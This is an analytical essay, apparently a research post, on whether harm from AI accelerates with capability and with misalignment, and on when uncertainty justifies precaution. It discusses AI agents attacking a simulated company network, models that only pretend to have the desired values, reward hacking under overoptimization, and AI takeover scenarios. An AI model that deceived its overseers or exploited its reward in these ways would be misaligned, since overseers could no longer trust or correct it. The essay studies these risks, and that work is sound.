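In each model, annual damage is the product of the number of attackers, the attacks each makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage from a successful attack. For ransomware against small firms, the baseline is 10 gangs, 200 attacks per gang, a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage per successful attack, which gives $102 million a year.

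A product like this can accelerate even if none of its factors does. If AI raised all four factors by 10%, losses would grow by 46%. Raising each factor by another 10% of its original value would add another 61% of the original loss. This effect may matter, because Murray and colleagues found that no single factor drove the increase across the nine models. The effect is limited, because a 6.4% chance of success can grow only about sixteenfold before reaching 100%.

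The estimates at the two higher levels are judgements. For ransomware against small firms, nine cybersecurity experts gave a best guess for each factor, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. They repeated this for five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty, each time assuming an AI that could solve that task and all the easier ones. After a discussion led by experienced forecasters, they gave a second set of answers. For the other eight attacks, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave estimates in the role of five different experts, and one human expert checked for implausible answers. A simulation then combined the estimates.

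The language model also estimated the attack that the human experts had studied, with these results:

| AI available to the gangs | 5th percentile | Most likely loss | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None that helps | – | $102m | – |
| Late 2025 | $9m | $103m | $1.7bn |
| Saturation | $30m | $196m | $2.9bn |

The human experts expected much larger increases, sometimes more than ten times as large. They and the language model mostly agreed about probabilities but not about quantities such as the number of gangs.

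### What three points can show

The most likely losses seem to accelerate, rising by about $1 million from the first level to the second and by about $92 million from the second to the third. They still accelerate when plotted against either benchmark score. On Cybench, for example, the first increase spans 55 percentage points and the second spans 45.

But the theorem concerns expected losses, and these distributions have long upper tails. Lognormal distributions fitted to the percentiles have averages of about $452 million for late-2025 AI and $778 million at saturation. If the three levels are evenly spaced, expected losses accelerate only if the baseline average is above roughly $125 million. The $102 million baseline figure is a product of best estimates and leaves out any upper tail, so the true average could be above or below that threshold.

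The spacing of the levels is also a problem, because benchmarks mainly rank AI systems and don't establish how far apart they are. The human experts' estimates for five tasks on each benchmark have the same weakness. They rose more steeply along BountyBench than along Cybench, perhaps only because the chosen BountyBench tasks cover a wider range of difficulty.

Changing the scale cannot straighten a curve that falls and then rises. The curves for ransomware against large firms and for espionage both do this, so their three points are convex on every scale. But the falls may not be real. Murray and colleagues attribute them partly to the language model's prediction that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to its tendency to give narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the upper tail. Three points are also too few to reveal an S-shape, which takes at least four.

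The reasons given for the estimates are more informative than the estimates themselves. For the attack on a large power company, the language model repeatedly wrote that current AI could not help much with sophisticated exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws), but that an AI at saturation probably could. Harm would accelerate as AI overcame that obstacle.

Harm could also accelerate if AI helped attackers reach richer victims. In the models, a gang seeks about $100,000 from a small firm and $1 million from a large one. But Murray and colleagues found no clear sign that AI would shift ransomware gangs towards larger firms. With AI, more attackers targeted large power companies, but the number of successful attacks grew less against these companies than against small ones.

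All these estimates assume that defences stay the same. They also leave out the possibility that profits will attract more attackers and that losses will lead victims to spend more on security.

### Low harm so far

In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. If METR is right, risk will rise with capability unless the safeguards improve. A curve that stays near zero and later rises must bend upward somewhere, but we can't tell from METR's judgement how sharply or for how long.

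*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This result is consistent with a harm curve that was still flat in mid-2025, but also with a straight line whose slope was too gentle for a trial of this size to detect. Detecting any curvature would require similar trials with stronger models.

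Nobody has yet filled this gap. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to derive common safety limits for AI developers from expected harm. They produced illustrative figures for hacking but found too little evidence to do the same for biological weapons.

### S-shaped harm

Some models that produce accelerating harm can do so only up to a point. Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, describes an economy where people rely on AI for reasoning that they can no longer do or check themselves. This dependence builds up as a debt, which becomes visible when the AI fails. Leverage is the total debt divided by people's total unaided ability, and the chance of a crisis is

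1 − exp(−*λM*Ω^*γ*)

where Ω is leverage, *M* measures how far a few AI systems dominate the market, *λ* is a constant and *γ* is at least 1.

Meng concludes that expected crisis losses are convex in leverage, and that small increases in leverage do disproportionate harm near a fragility threshold. Meng assumes that the chance of a crisis is convex in leverage and also approaches 100% as leverage grows. No probability can do both over the whole range. If *γ* is 2, the chance of a crisis is convex in leverage only until it reaches 39%, and if *γ* is 1, it is concave from the start. Expected losses accelerate for longer because crises also get worse as leverage grows. If a crisis's damage is proportional to leverage and *γ* is 2, expected losses accelerate until the chance of a crisis is 78%.

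Leverage is also different from capability, so losses that are convex in leverage are not necessarily convex in capability. In the model, people hand over more of their thinking as AI improves, which raises leverage. High leverage then lowers the quality of AI, because fewer people can catch its errors. The model is theoretical, and its main empirical support is a field experiment in which consultants with AI did worse than a control group on problems beyond the AI's ability. The experiment did not involve a crisis or a gradual loss of skill.

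Anterola and colleagues calculate the chance that an attack with several steps succeeds by multiplying the chances of completing each step, given that the earlier ones worked. If each step's chance follows the logistic curve that Epoch AI uses for benchmark scores, the whole attack's chance of success also follows an S-shape as AI becomes more capable.

| Capability | One-step attack succeeds | Six-step attack succeeds |
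|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 73% | 15% |
| 2 | 88% | 47% |
| 3 | 95% | 75% |
| 4 | 98% | 90% |

When capability averages 1, uncertainty about it has opposite effects on the two attacks. Compared with a known capability of 1, even odds of a capability of 0 or 2 lower the one-step attack's chance of success from 73% to 69% but raise the six-step attack's from 15% to 24%. When capability averages 3, even odds of 2 or 4 lower the six-step attack's chance of success too, from 75% to 68%.

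On this curve, the success rate of an attack with *K* steps stops accelerating when each step succeeds with probability *K*/(*K* + 1). At that point, a six-step attack succeeds 40% of the time, and for very long attacks the figure approaches 37%. With more steps, the acceleration ends at a higher level of capability, but not at a higher rate of success.

A hacking test that Anterola and colleagues use as their main measure of capability fits the early part of such a curve. In the test, an AI agent tries to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps.

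| Model | Average steps completed | Full takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 6 of 10 |

The last two models together took over the network in 40% of their attempts. If the success rate rose in a straight line from zero steps to that point, the three weaker models would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of failing every attempt. The success rate therefore accelerates with the number of steps completed. The design of the test makes this likely, because an agent that completes 31 steps still counts as a failure.

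Mythos Preview's 60% is already beyond the point where the simple model stops accelerating. The same AI might still be near the bottom of the curve against a better-defended network. Total harm combines many such curves, so it could continue to accelerate if the harder targets are also the more valuable ones. However, allowing a model to process more text during an attack brings diminishing returns, because performance on the test rises with the logarithm of that amount.

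### A plateau

Harm may also level off because people and organisations are slow to change. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that human and organisational change, more than capability, will set the pace of AI's effects. Companies and criminals can't necessarily put an AI system to use twice as fast just because it is twice as capable. Each further gain in capability would then add less harm by a given date. The deep ocean has a similar effect on climate damage, because it delays warming more if the climate is more sensitive.

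The ransomware models provide some support for a plateau. The number of attacks per gang was not the largest source of change in any of the nine scenarios. According to the language model, gangs would still lack the infrastructure for many more attacks, and police would be more likely to detect them if they tried.

This argument is weaker where attackers change faster than their victims. Murray and colleagues left new defences out of their models because they expected attackers to adopt AI sooner. A hospital that takes months to update its software gives a criminal with a better tool more time to use it. Slow change might therefore limit harm from automated hiring or medical advice but increase harm from hacking.

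### A peak followed by decline

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. In its simple models of invasions and cyberattacks, growing investment favours attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high. Software has a limited number of flaws, so a defender who searches hard enough will eventually find and repair almost every flaw an attacker could use. If more capable AI works like a larger investment by both sides, harm rises to a peak and then falls.

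A toy model shows how this works. Suppose attackers and defenders search a program independently, and each finds any given flaw with probability 1 − *e*⁻ᶜ, where *c* is the capability of the AI they both use. Defenders repair every flaw they find. The share of flaws that attackers know about and defenders have missed is

(1 − *e*⁻ᶜ) × *e*⁻ᶜ

The table compares this case with two others. In one, defenders search twice as hard as attackers. In the other, both sides search equally hard but half the computers never receive the repairs.

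| Capability *c* | Equal effort | Defenders search twice as hard | Half of computers unrepaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 8% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 14% | 32% |
| 1 | 23% | 9% | 43% |
| 2 | 12% | 2% | 49% |
| 4 | 2% | 0.03% | 50% |

If both sides search equally hard, the share peaks at 25%, when each side finds half of the flaws. If defenders search twice as hard, the peak is lower and comes earlier. If half of the computers stay unrepaired, the share levels off at 50% instead of declining. Whether harm peaks or levels off may therefore depend less on AI than on how many people install updates.

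Harm does not accelerate as it rises in any of the three columns. With equal effort, the curve is concave until each side finds three quarters of the flaws, which is past the peak, and then convex as harm continues to fall. Uncertainty about capability therefore lowers expected harm near the peak and raises it far beyond the peak, where the danger is that the AI turns out weaker than expected. If an attack needed several unrepaired flaws at once, the curve would be convex at first, for the same reason as with an attack that has several steps.

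In April 2026, Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start through Project Glasswing. It limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software. Other AI systems have also found many flaws. Anterola and colleagues cite one that found 203 confirmed flaws in open-source software that the software's developers hadn't known about.

But a particular model may not help defenders as much as attackers. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, while its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Defenders mainly need to find flaws, while attackers also have to exploit them, so a jump in exploitation alone could help attackers more. The seven-month figure describes how fast capability is growing over time, not how harm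 grows with capability.

Restricting access can also make harm fall even as capability rises. Anterola and colleagues assume that harm is proportional to exposure, which they set at 1 for a model open to the public. By their illustrative figures, exposure would have to fall to about 0.015 to keep the added harm from hacking below $1 billion a year. At that exposure, a restricted model that completed 60% of its attacks would do less than a twentieth of the harm of a public model that completed 20%. They warn that no existing system of restricted access has been shown to reduce exposure that far. The restriction would also have to last, because harm would rise sharply if criminals obtained the stronger model or developed one of their own.

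The Bank for International Settlements considers it unclear whether the latest AI models will strengthen or weaken cybersecurity overall, because that depends on whether attackers or defenders make better use of them.

### Expert ratings of severity

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over the next five years. Lewandowsky, whose blog posts started the 2012 dispute, is one of the study's many authors. The experts answered in three rounds and could revise their ratings after seeing other people's reasons. They rated severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic, for example more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses).

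If organisations and governments carried on as usual, the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. For AI with dangerous capabilities, they estimated a 21.5% chance and an average severity of 3.49. With practical safeguards, they still put the chance above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

These ratings show that experts think a wide range of harm is possible. They don't show how harm changes with capability, because the experts rated harm over a period of time, not at different levels of AI capability. Average severity also hides much of the uncertainty. A "substantial" financial harm costs $1 million to $100 million, and a "severe" one costs $100 million to $10 billion. If substantial and catastrophic harm each have a 50% chance, the average score is the same as for a certain severe harm, but the expected loss is more than $50 billion instead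 of at most $10 billion.

The financial threshold for catastrophe is also much easier to reach than a million deaths. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, five times the threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent, so 21.5% should not be read as the chance of mass death.

### Where acceleration is plausible

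The case for convexity is strongest for attacks that require many difficult steps and still usually fail. Intrusions into well-defended networks fit this description, and so might biological weapons made by novices, if the laboratory obstacles resemble a chain of steps. In the simple model, harm accelerates until such attacks succeed about 40% of the time. Better defences could end the acceleration sooner. It could last longer if each success also did more damage, for instance by disabling a service that many companies share. The BIS notes that ransomware and similar attacks can now hit several organisations at once.

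Accelerating harm is less plausible for simple crimes such as invoice fraud. AI in late 2025 already gave attackers substantial help with these, and the remaining limits may be the number of victims and the attackers' resources. For loss of human control, METR's judgement suggests that current systems are still in the range where harm is low. As capability grows, harm could accelerate gradually or jump suddenly at a threshold, and nobody has evidence that shows which.

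Even where harm accelerates at first, uncertainty about capability may be too wide for that to matter. In the six-step example, an AI with a capability of 2 succeeds 47% of the time. If its capability is equally likely to be 1 or 3, the average success rate is 45%, and if it is equally likely to be 0 or 4, the average is 46%. Uncertainty makes almost no difference here because the extra harm from the convex part of the curve roughly cancels the reduction from the concave part.

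## Whether harm accelerates with the degree of misalignment

The damage a capable AI system does also depends on its aims. Let *m* measure misalignment, from 0 for a system with exactly the intended aims to 1 for one whose aims have nothing to do with human values. As with capability, the scale would have to be defined independently of harm before anyone could measure how harm curves along it. Even so, two familiar views about AI imply curves that bend in opposite directions.

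### Fragile values and tolerable errors

On one view, human values are fragile, so an AI that gets them slightly wrong creates a future with almost no value. Harm then rises steeply with the degree of misalignment *m* at first and levels off, as in 1 − exp(−5*m*), where a harm of 1 means losing everything. Another view is that small errors are tolerable or correct themselves, so harm barely rises at first and climbs steeply later, as in *m*⁵.

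| Misalignment | Harm if values are fragile | Harm if small errors are tolerable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for certain | 0.39 | 0.00001 |
| Even odds of 0 or 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.00016 |
| 0.5 for certain | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Even odds of 0 or 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The fragile curve is the more alarming view, but uncertainty lowers expected harm on it because it is concave. Uncertainty raises expected harm on the more reassuring tolerant curve, which is convex. If a misalignment of 0.5 already destroys nearly everything, a worse result adds little harm, while perfect alignment could save almost everything. Uncertainty lowers expected harm substantially only if there is a real chance of perfect alignment. On the fragile curve, replacing a certain misalignment of 0.5 with an even chance of 0.4 or 0.6 lowers expected harm only from 0.92 to 0.91.

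Someone who thinks values are fragile therefore has good reason to fear misaligned AI, but uncertainty about the degree of misalignment isn't a further reason unless it also raises the average degree of misalignment.

### Leaving out a value or getting it slightly wrong

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that losing one dimension of value can make the whole future worthless, though he added that this is true only of some dimensions. He imagined a mind that had almost every human value but lacked our dislike of repetition. It would find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might value the feelings people enjoy but not the things those feelings are about, so it would have the feeling of discovery without discovering anything. If he is right, harm depends on which value is missing, and a single number like *m* does not record that.

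Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objected that removing a value is a strange test of fragility. A face without a nose looks nothing like a normal face, but image generators trained on photographs rarely leave out the nose. Similarly, a person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, but an AI that learns from many examples is more likely to get the strength of each value slightly wrong.

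Grace also pointed out that people's values differ, and that one person might reach different values depending on how their reflection went. A future decided by an AI whose values fell within that range would be no worse, on average, than one decided by some other human. Grace wrote that it is not known how close to human values is close enough.

Grace allowed for one much larger error, in which training produces a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the desired values, while its real aims could be almost anything. Suppose there is a 95% chance that *m* is 0.02 and a 5% chance that it is 1, for an average of 0.069. On the tolerant curve, expected harm is 0.05, compared with about two millionths if *m* were certain to be 0.069. On the fragile curve, the same uncertainty reduces expected harm from 0.29 to 0.14. So the convexity argument is strongest for people who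 share Grace's optimism about ordinary errors but still worry about deception.

### Errors that correct themselves

Paul Christiano's 2017 post *Corrigibility* gives another reason to expect harm to rise slowly at first as misalignment grows. It describes a corrigible AI as one that helps people notice and fix its mistakes and keeps them informed and in control. Such an AI would want its successors to share its overseer's preferences, even if it knew them only approximately, so errors would shrink from one generation of AI to the next. Most other agents would pass their errors on, because they would want successors that share their own preferences. Christiano called the range of starting points from which errors would shrink a broad basin of attraction.

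The edge of a basin affects how harm curves with misalignment. Suppose each AI designs the next, and an alignment error below 0.5, inside the basin, halves with every generation, while an error above 0.5 moves halfway to 1. After five generations, an initial error of 0.4 has shrunk to about 0.01 and one of 0.6 has grown to about 0.99. If harm equals the final error, replacing a certain initial error of 0.4 with even odds of 0.2 or 0.6 raises expected harm from 0.01 to 0.50. Replacing a certain 0.6 with even odds of 0.4 or 0.8 lowers it from 0.99 to 0.50. In this example, uncertainty about the initial error raises expected harm only if the expected error is inside the basin.

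Christiano conceded that some small changes would push an agent out of the basin. An AI that accepts correction only because it shares its overseer's long-term values could become an adversary if those values diverged slightly. Carlsmith argued similarly in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* that safe instruction-following tolerates much more error than getting an AI's long-term goals right. Whether a given degree of error is harmless or disastrous may therefore depend on the AI's design.

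According to *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, the basin is an abstract description of engineers testing a system, understanding its problems and designing fixes. If so, the size of an error matters less than whether engineers can find it in time.

### Objectives that omit something people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about the effect of leaving values out of an AI's objective. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. The AI's objective includes only some of these attributes, and the AI keeps changing the world to score higher on that objective. If this process reaches a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the AI could still shift resources from it to an attribute in the objective.

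This need not be terrible if the lowest level is tolerable. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the loss can be arbitrarily large if changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Under those conditions, pursuing an objective that omits any attribute may do good at first but eventually does harm, whichever attributes it includes.

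The proof assumes that everything people value uses up resources. A commenter on *On the fragility of values* noted that the modern world produces a great deal of carbon dioxide although no one is trying to. An omitted value could likewise survive as a by-product, and the theorem would not apply to it.

The theorem also treats an objective as either complete or incomplete, so it doesn't give the harm from intermediate errors, but a variation on one of the paper's examples does. A company's recommendation system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the AI gives a weight of 1 to the first three and a smaller weight to well-being. The table shows how much of the best possible value is lost once the AI has finished optimising. One column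 defines total value as the sum of the four attributes, as in the original example, and the other defines it as their product, which is zero if any attribute is zero.

| Weight on well-being | Loss if values add up | Loss if values multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 2.9% | 24% |
| 0 | 13% | 100% |

In both columns, harm accelerates as the weight falls. In the second, a single omission is as disastrous as Yudkowsky feared, but a weight that is 10% too low causes a loss of less than 1%, because moving a few resources from one good thing to another makes little difference near the best state. Yudkowsky and Grace can therefore both be right, and harm is convex in the size of the error.

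Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proposed two remedies. If the AI can leave the attributes omitted from its objective unchanged, people can give it a suitable objective for which any higher score also makes them better off. People can also keep updating the objective to cover what matters most at the time. Updating guarantees improvement, up to a point, if the AI wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

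Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, applied the omission result to an AI that has taken over the economy. They described five ways in which this could go wrong:

- The AI does not care about people at all, and they die at once.
- Its idea of human consumption is too narrow and leaves out something vital, such as oxygen or fresh water.
- Its idea is too wide and includes something lethal, such as an addictive new drug.
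- Economic growth has side effects that gradually raise the risk of extinction.
- The AI stops working after people have come to depend on it.

In the second and third cases the AI's aims are much closer to human aims than in the first, but humanity still dies out. Extinction may just take longer, for instance until the AI invents a way to produce the rest of what people consume without the vital part. The value of this delay depends on discounting. At 2% a year, with constant wellbeing, extinction after 50 years destroys 37% of the discounted value of the future, compared with 100% for immediate extinction. Without discounting, a 50-year delay hardly matters if the future is long, and harm is close to a step from none to total. Growiec and Prettner assumed these outcomes to compare how bad they would be, so their list is not evidence that small misalignments cause extinction.

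### A small error with the worst possible result

Small errors in the weights did little harm in the recommendation example because the AI moved resources gradually. In other settings, a slight change in its objective can make an AI switch to a completely different plan. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) constructed such a case in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, using an AI that learns from people's choices and confuses means with ends. For example, if Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream for her health, the AI may conclude that she enjoys vegetables.

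They defined a degree of confusion, *β*, between 0 and 1:

proxy reward = (1 − *β*) × true reward + *β* × value

Here the value of a situation includes the rewards that people expect to follow from it. In the example, the AI repeatedly passes through three situations. It waits in the first, with no reward, and leaves with probability *ε* at each step. The second is a means of reaching the goal and has a reward of −1. The third is the goal and has a reward of *M*, after which the AI returns to the start. The AI can also stay in the second situation forever, receiving −1 at each step and never reaching the goal, which is the worst possible plan.

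Marklund and colleagues proved that any fixed degree of confusion *β*, however small, leads to the worst plan if *M* is large enough and *ε* small enough. For given values of *M* and *ε*, harm jumps at a single value of *β*. With *M* = 20 and *ε* = 1/15, the values in their illustration, the AI follows the best plan until *β* reaches about 13% and the worst plan after that. With *M* = 1,000 and *ε* = 1/1,000, it switches at about 0.2%. As with a capability threshold, the effect of uncertainty depends on which side of the jump *β* would otherwise fall. As the jump moves toward zero, almost no values of *β* lie below it, and the curve becomes an extreme version of the fragile one.

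The theorem covers only this example, as the paper points out. But the paper also finds that a common method of learning rewards from human choices can make the confusion complete, even with unlimited data, if the method treats choices made for later rewards as choices made for immediate ones. This weakens Grace's argument that more data brings an AI's values closer to ours, because more data removes random errors but not an error in how the AI interprets the data.

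In a later paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) measured alignment by how many bits of information an objective contains about what people want. They proved that an objective based on outcomes needs a prohibitive number of bits to be safe for a very capable AI to pursue. The AI needs to know of a safe outcome it can reach, and since most outcomes turn out to be unreachable, the objective has to identify an enormous number of safe ones. The main theorem assumes that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other, but a second theorem allows for groups of similar outcomes.

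The bound behind this alarming conclusion is convex. In the paper's simplest case, if 1% of outcomes are safe, having half of the information needed to guarantee safety allows at most a 64% chance of a safe outcome. An equal chance of having all of the information or none allows at most about 50%, so uncertainty makes the best achievable result worse. But if realistic objectives contain only a tiny fraction of the information needed, they are all at the dangerous end of the curve, which matters more than its overall shape.

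### Rewards optimised too far

The best experimental evidence comes from language models trained to score highly on an imperfect measure of human preferences. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train a language model to score highly on it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when this training goes too far. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, optimised a language model against each proxy, and tracked the language model's score on the gold model.

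They measured optimisation by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, which is a standard measure of how far a model's answers have moved from where they started. In one method, best-of-*n*, the model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The other method was reinforcement learning. The gold scores followed two formulas:

best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

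Here *α* and *β* are constants that depend on the proxy (this *β* is unrelated to the degree of confusion above). In both formulas the gold score rises, peaks and falls while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it later predicted results up to *n* = 60,000.

The gold score is concave in *d*, so the loss is convex in *d*. If *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.25, the best-of-*n* score peaks at 1 when *d* is 2, but even odds of *d* = 1 or *d* = 3 give an expected score of 0.75. For reinforcement learning, convexity again depends on the scale. If we measure distance by the KL divergence instead of its square root, the loss is convex only until the gold score has fallen back to its starting value, and concave after that.

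These curves show how harm changes with optimisation pressure for a proxy with a fixed flaw. The flaw appears mainly in *β*, which was smaller for larger proxies. In the reinforcement learning experiments that varied only the size of the proxy, the same *α* fitted every proxy. At any fixed *d*, both formulas are linear in *β*, so if *β* is the measure of misalignment, uncertainty that leaves its mean unchanged does not affect the expected score. In the best-of-*n* example, the expected score at *d* = 2 is 1 whether *β* is known to be 0.25 or is equally likely to be 0.125 or 0.375.

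The spread helps if developers can watch the true score and stop at the peak. The peak is *α*²/(4*β*), which is 2 for the better proxy and 0.67 for the worse one, so the average rises to 1.33. This gain again comes from learning, and it depends on being able to observe the true score, which developers of real systems can't do.

The 2022 curves also match results in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted those too, with half the error of a quadratic. The usual explanation, given in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), is that strong optimisation pushes a model towards answers that were rare in its judge's training data, where superficial features dominate the score.

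Later research has focused on when the fall begins. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), earlier results show that over-optimisation can be harmful or harmless, depending on whether extreme values are more common in the proxy's errors or in the true goal. Two proxies with the same average error can therefore do very different amounts of harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that developers of general-purpose AI need a limit on optimisation because nobody can tell in advance where the fall will begin. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how the peak depends on the number of human comparisons behind the proxy. This comes closer to a curve for misalignment itself, because developers can vary and count the comparisons.

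### Near misses

All the curves so far assume that more misalignment is at least as bad as less, which the writer Brian Tomasik and others have questioned. An AI with completely alien aims might leave a universe without people or anything like them. An AI with almost the right aims might create vast numbers of conscious beings but get something essential about their lives wrong, which could be worse than an empty universe.

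Marklund and colleagues' 2026 paper formalises the extreme case, in which an AI maximises the exact opposite of what people want. Such an AI would typically do far more harm than one pursuing an arbitrary goal, yet its code could differ from an aligned AI's by a single minus sign.

If near misses are that bad, harm rises to a peak and then falls as misalignment increases. Suppose harm is 0 at *m* = 0, 3 at *m* = 0.2 and 1 at *m* = 1, where a harm of 1 is equivalent to an empty universe. An 80% chance of perfect alignment and a 20% chance of wholly alien aims has the same average misalignment as a certain *m* of 0.2, but the expected harm is 0.2 instead of 3. Reducing misalignment from 1 to 0.2 would triple the harm, so lower average misalignment would not always be better.

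How likely such near misses are is a separate question. Grace could not describe a slight difference from human values that would be catastrophic and that a well-trained AI might plausibly have. The sign error is an example in principle, but it would be easy to notice in testing because the AI would do badly at everything. A subtler error that passed the tests and still caused enormous suffering would better support Tomasik's worry.

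### Capability and misalignment together

An AI does little harm if it can do very little, even if it is badly misaligned, or if it has the right aims, even if it is very capable. The simplest formula with both properties multiplies capability *c* by misalignment *m*. As in the multi-step estimates of AI risk, independent uncertainty about the two factors leaves the expected product unchanged, while positive correlation raises it and negative correlation lowers it. The table shows this formula and two others, first with both factors known to be 1 and then with each equally likely to be 0 or 2.

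| | *c* × *m* | *c*² × *m* | *c* × (1 − exp(−5*m*)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both certain to be 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Independent | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| High or low together | 2 | 4 | 1.00 |
| One high when the other is low | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second formula has the same form as the damaging term in Gao and colleagues' best-of-*n* result, *βd*², if optimisation pressure stands for capability and *β* for misalignment. Independent uncertainty then doubles expected harm, and all of the increase comes from uncertainty about capability. In the third formula, where values are fragile, independent uncertainty halves expected harm, and even perfect correlation does little more than cancel that reduction.

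In Growiec and Prettner's model, the probability of one path to doom is the chance that AI takes over times the chance that it is misaligned if it does, so correlation between those two uncertain chances would matter there too.

There is little evidence on whether capability and misalignment rise together. Philosophers often cite the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, but it doesn't cover how often each combination occurs. Christiano expected smarter systems to be better at predicting what their overseers want, which would make the correlation negative. He also reported Yudkowsky's opposite concern, that a system might seem corrigible while less capable than people and develop extreme behaviour later.

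Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model exploited the proxy no more than the smaller one, and its gold score peaked after almost the same amount of optimisation. But neither model could deliberately manipulate the reward model, and the researchers warned that their trends might break down for systems that could do so.

Capability may also change how much harm a given error does. Grace thought that incentives keep many people with bad values from doing much damage, but would probably work less well on more capable AI. Marklund and colleagues proved in 2026 that an objective with very little information about what people want can still be useful if the AI pursuing it is limited enough, although a sufficiently capable AI pursuing the same objective would cause a catastrophe. If the range of tolerable errors shrinks as capability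 grows, the harm curve could be flat and then convex for a weak system, but steep and then concave for a strong one. Uncertainty about a system's alignment would then raise expected harm while the system was weak and lower it once the system was strong.

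## When more uncertainty justifies more precaution

Uncertainty can raise the expected harm from a threat without making prevention more worthwhile. The value of a precaution is the difference between expected harm without it and expected harm with it, and that difference can grow, shrink or stay the same as uncertainty increases. Lewandowsky, Ballard and Pancost (2015) did not make this distinction in *Uncertainty as knowledge* when they wrote that uncertainty provides "an added impetus for concern and hence for climate mitigation". Whether greater concern justifies more mitigation depends on marginal harm and on how the mitigation works.

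### Prevention that subtracts a fixed amount

Suppose a precaution lowers the uncertain quantity *X* by a fixed amount *a*, whatever *X* turns out to be. Its expected benefit is

E[*D*(*X*)] − E[*D*(*X* − *a*)]

The expected benefit of removing a small amount *a* is about *a* × E[*D*′(*X*)], the amount removed times expected marginal harm. The theorem on mean-preserving spreads applies to *D*′ as well as to *D*, so no spread can lower the expected benefit if marginal harm is convex, but some spread will lower it if marginal harm bends downward anywhere. Convex harm is therefore not enough to ensure that more uncertainty never reduces the benefit. The third derivative of harm, *D*‴, must also be nonnegative.

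The table shows the value of a technology that reliably cools the planet by 1°C, both when warming without it is certain to be 3°C and when warming is equally likely to be 1°C or 5°C. All three damage functions give damages of 2.6% of GDP at 3°C.

| Damage grows with | Expected damage, certain → uncertain | Benefit of 1°C of cooling, certain → uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| *T*¹·⁵ | 2.6 → 3.0% | 1.16 → 1.03% |
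| *T*² (Annan's function) | 2.6 → 3.7% | 1.42 → 1.42% |
| *T*³ | 2.6 → 6.0% | 1.80 → 2.93% |

With quadratic damages, uncertainty raises expected damage by 44% but gives no extra reason to buy the technology. With an exponent of 1.5, which fitted Howard and Sterner's data best, uncertainty raises expected damage but lowers the technology's value. The technology prevents more damage at 5°C of warming than at 3°C, but this increase is smaller than the drop from 3°C to 1°C.

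Economists first encountered this condition in the theory of saving. When their future income becomes less certain, people save more if their marginal utility is convex, a property economists call prudence. Disliking risk is not enough because, as Gollier and Kimball explain, the decision depends on how a spread changes expected marginal utility.

### Prevention that scales the threat down

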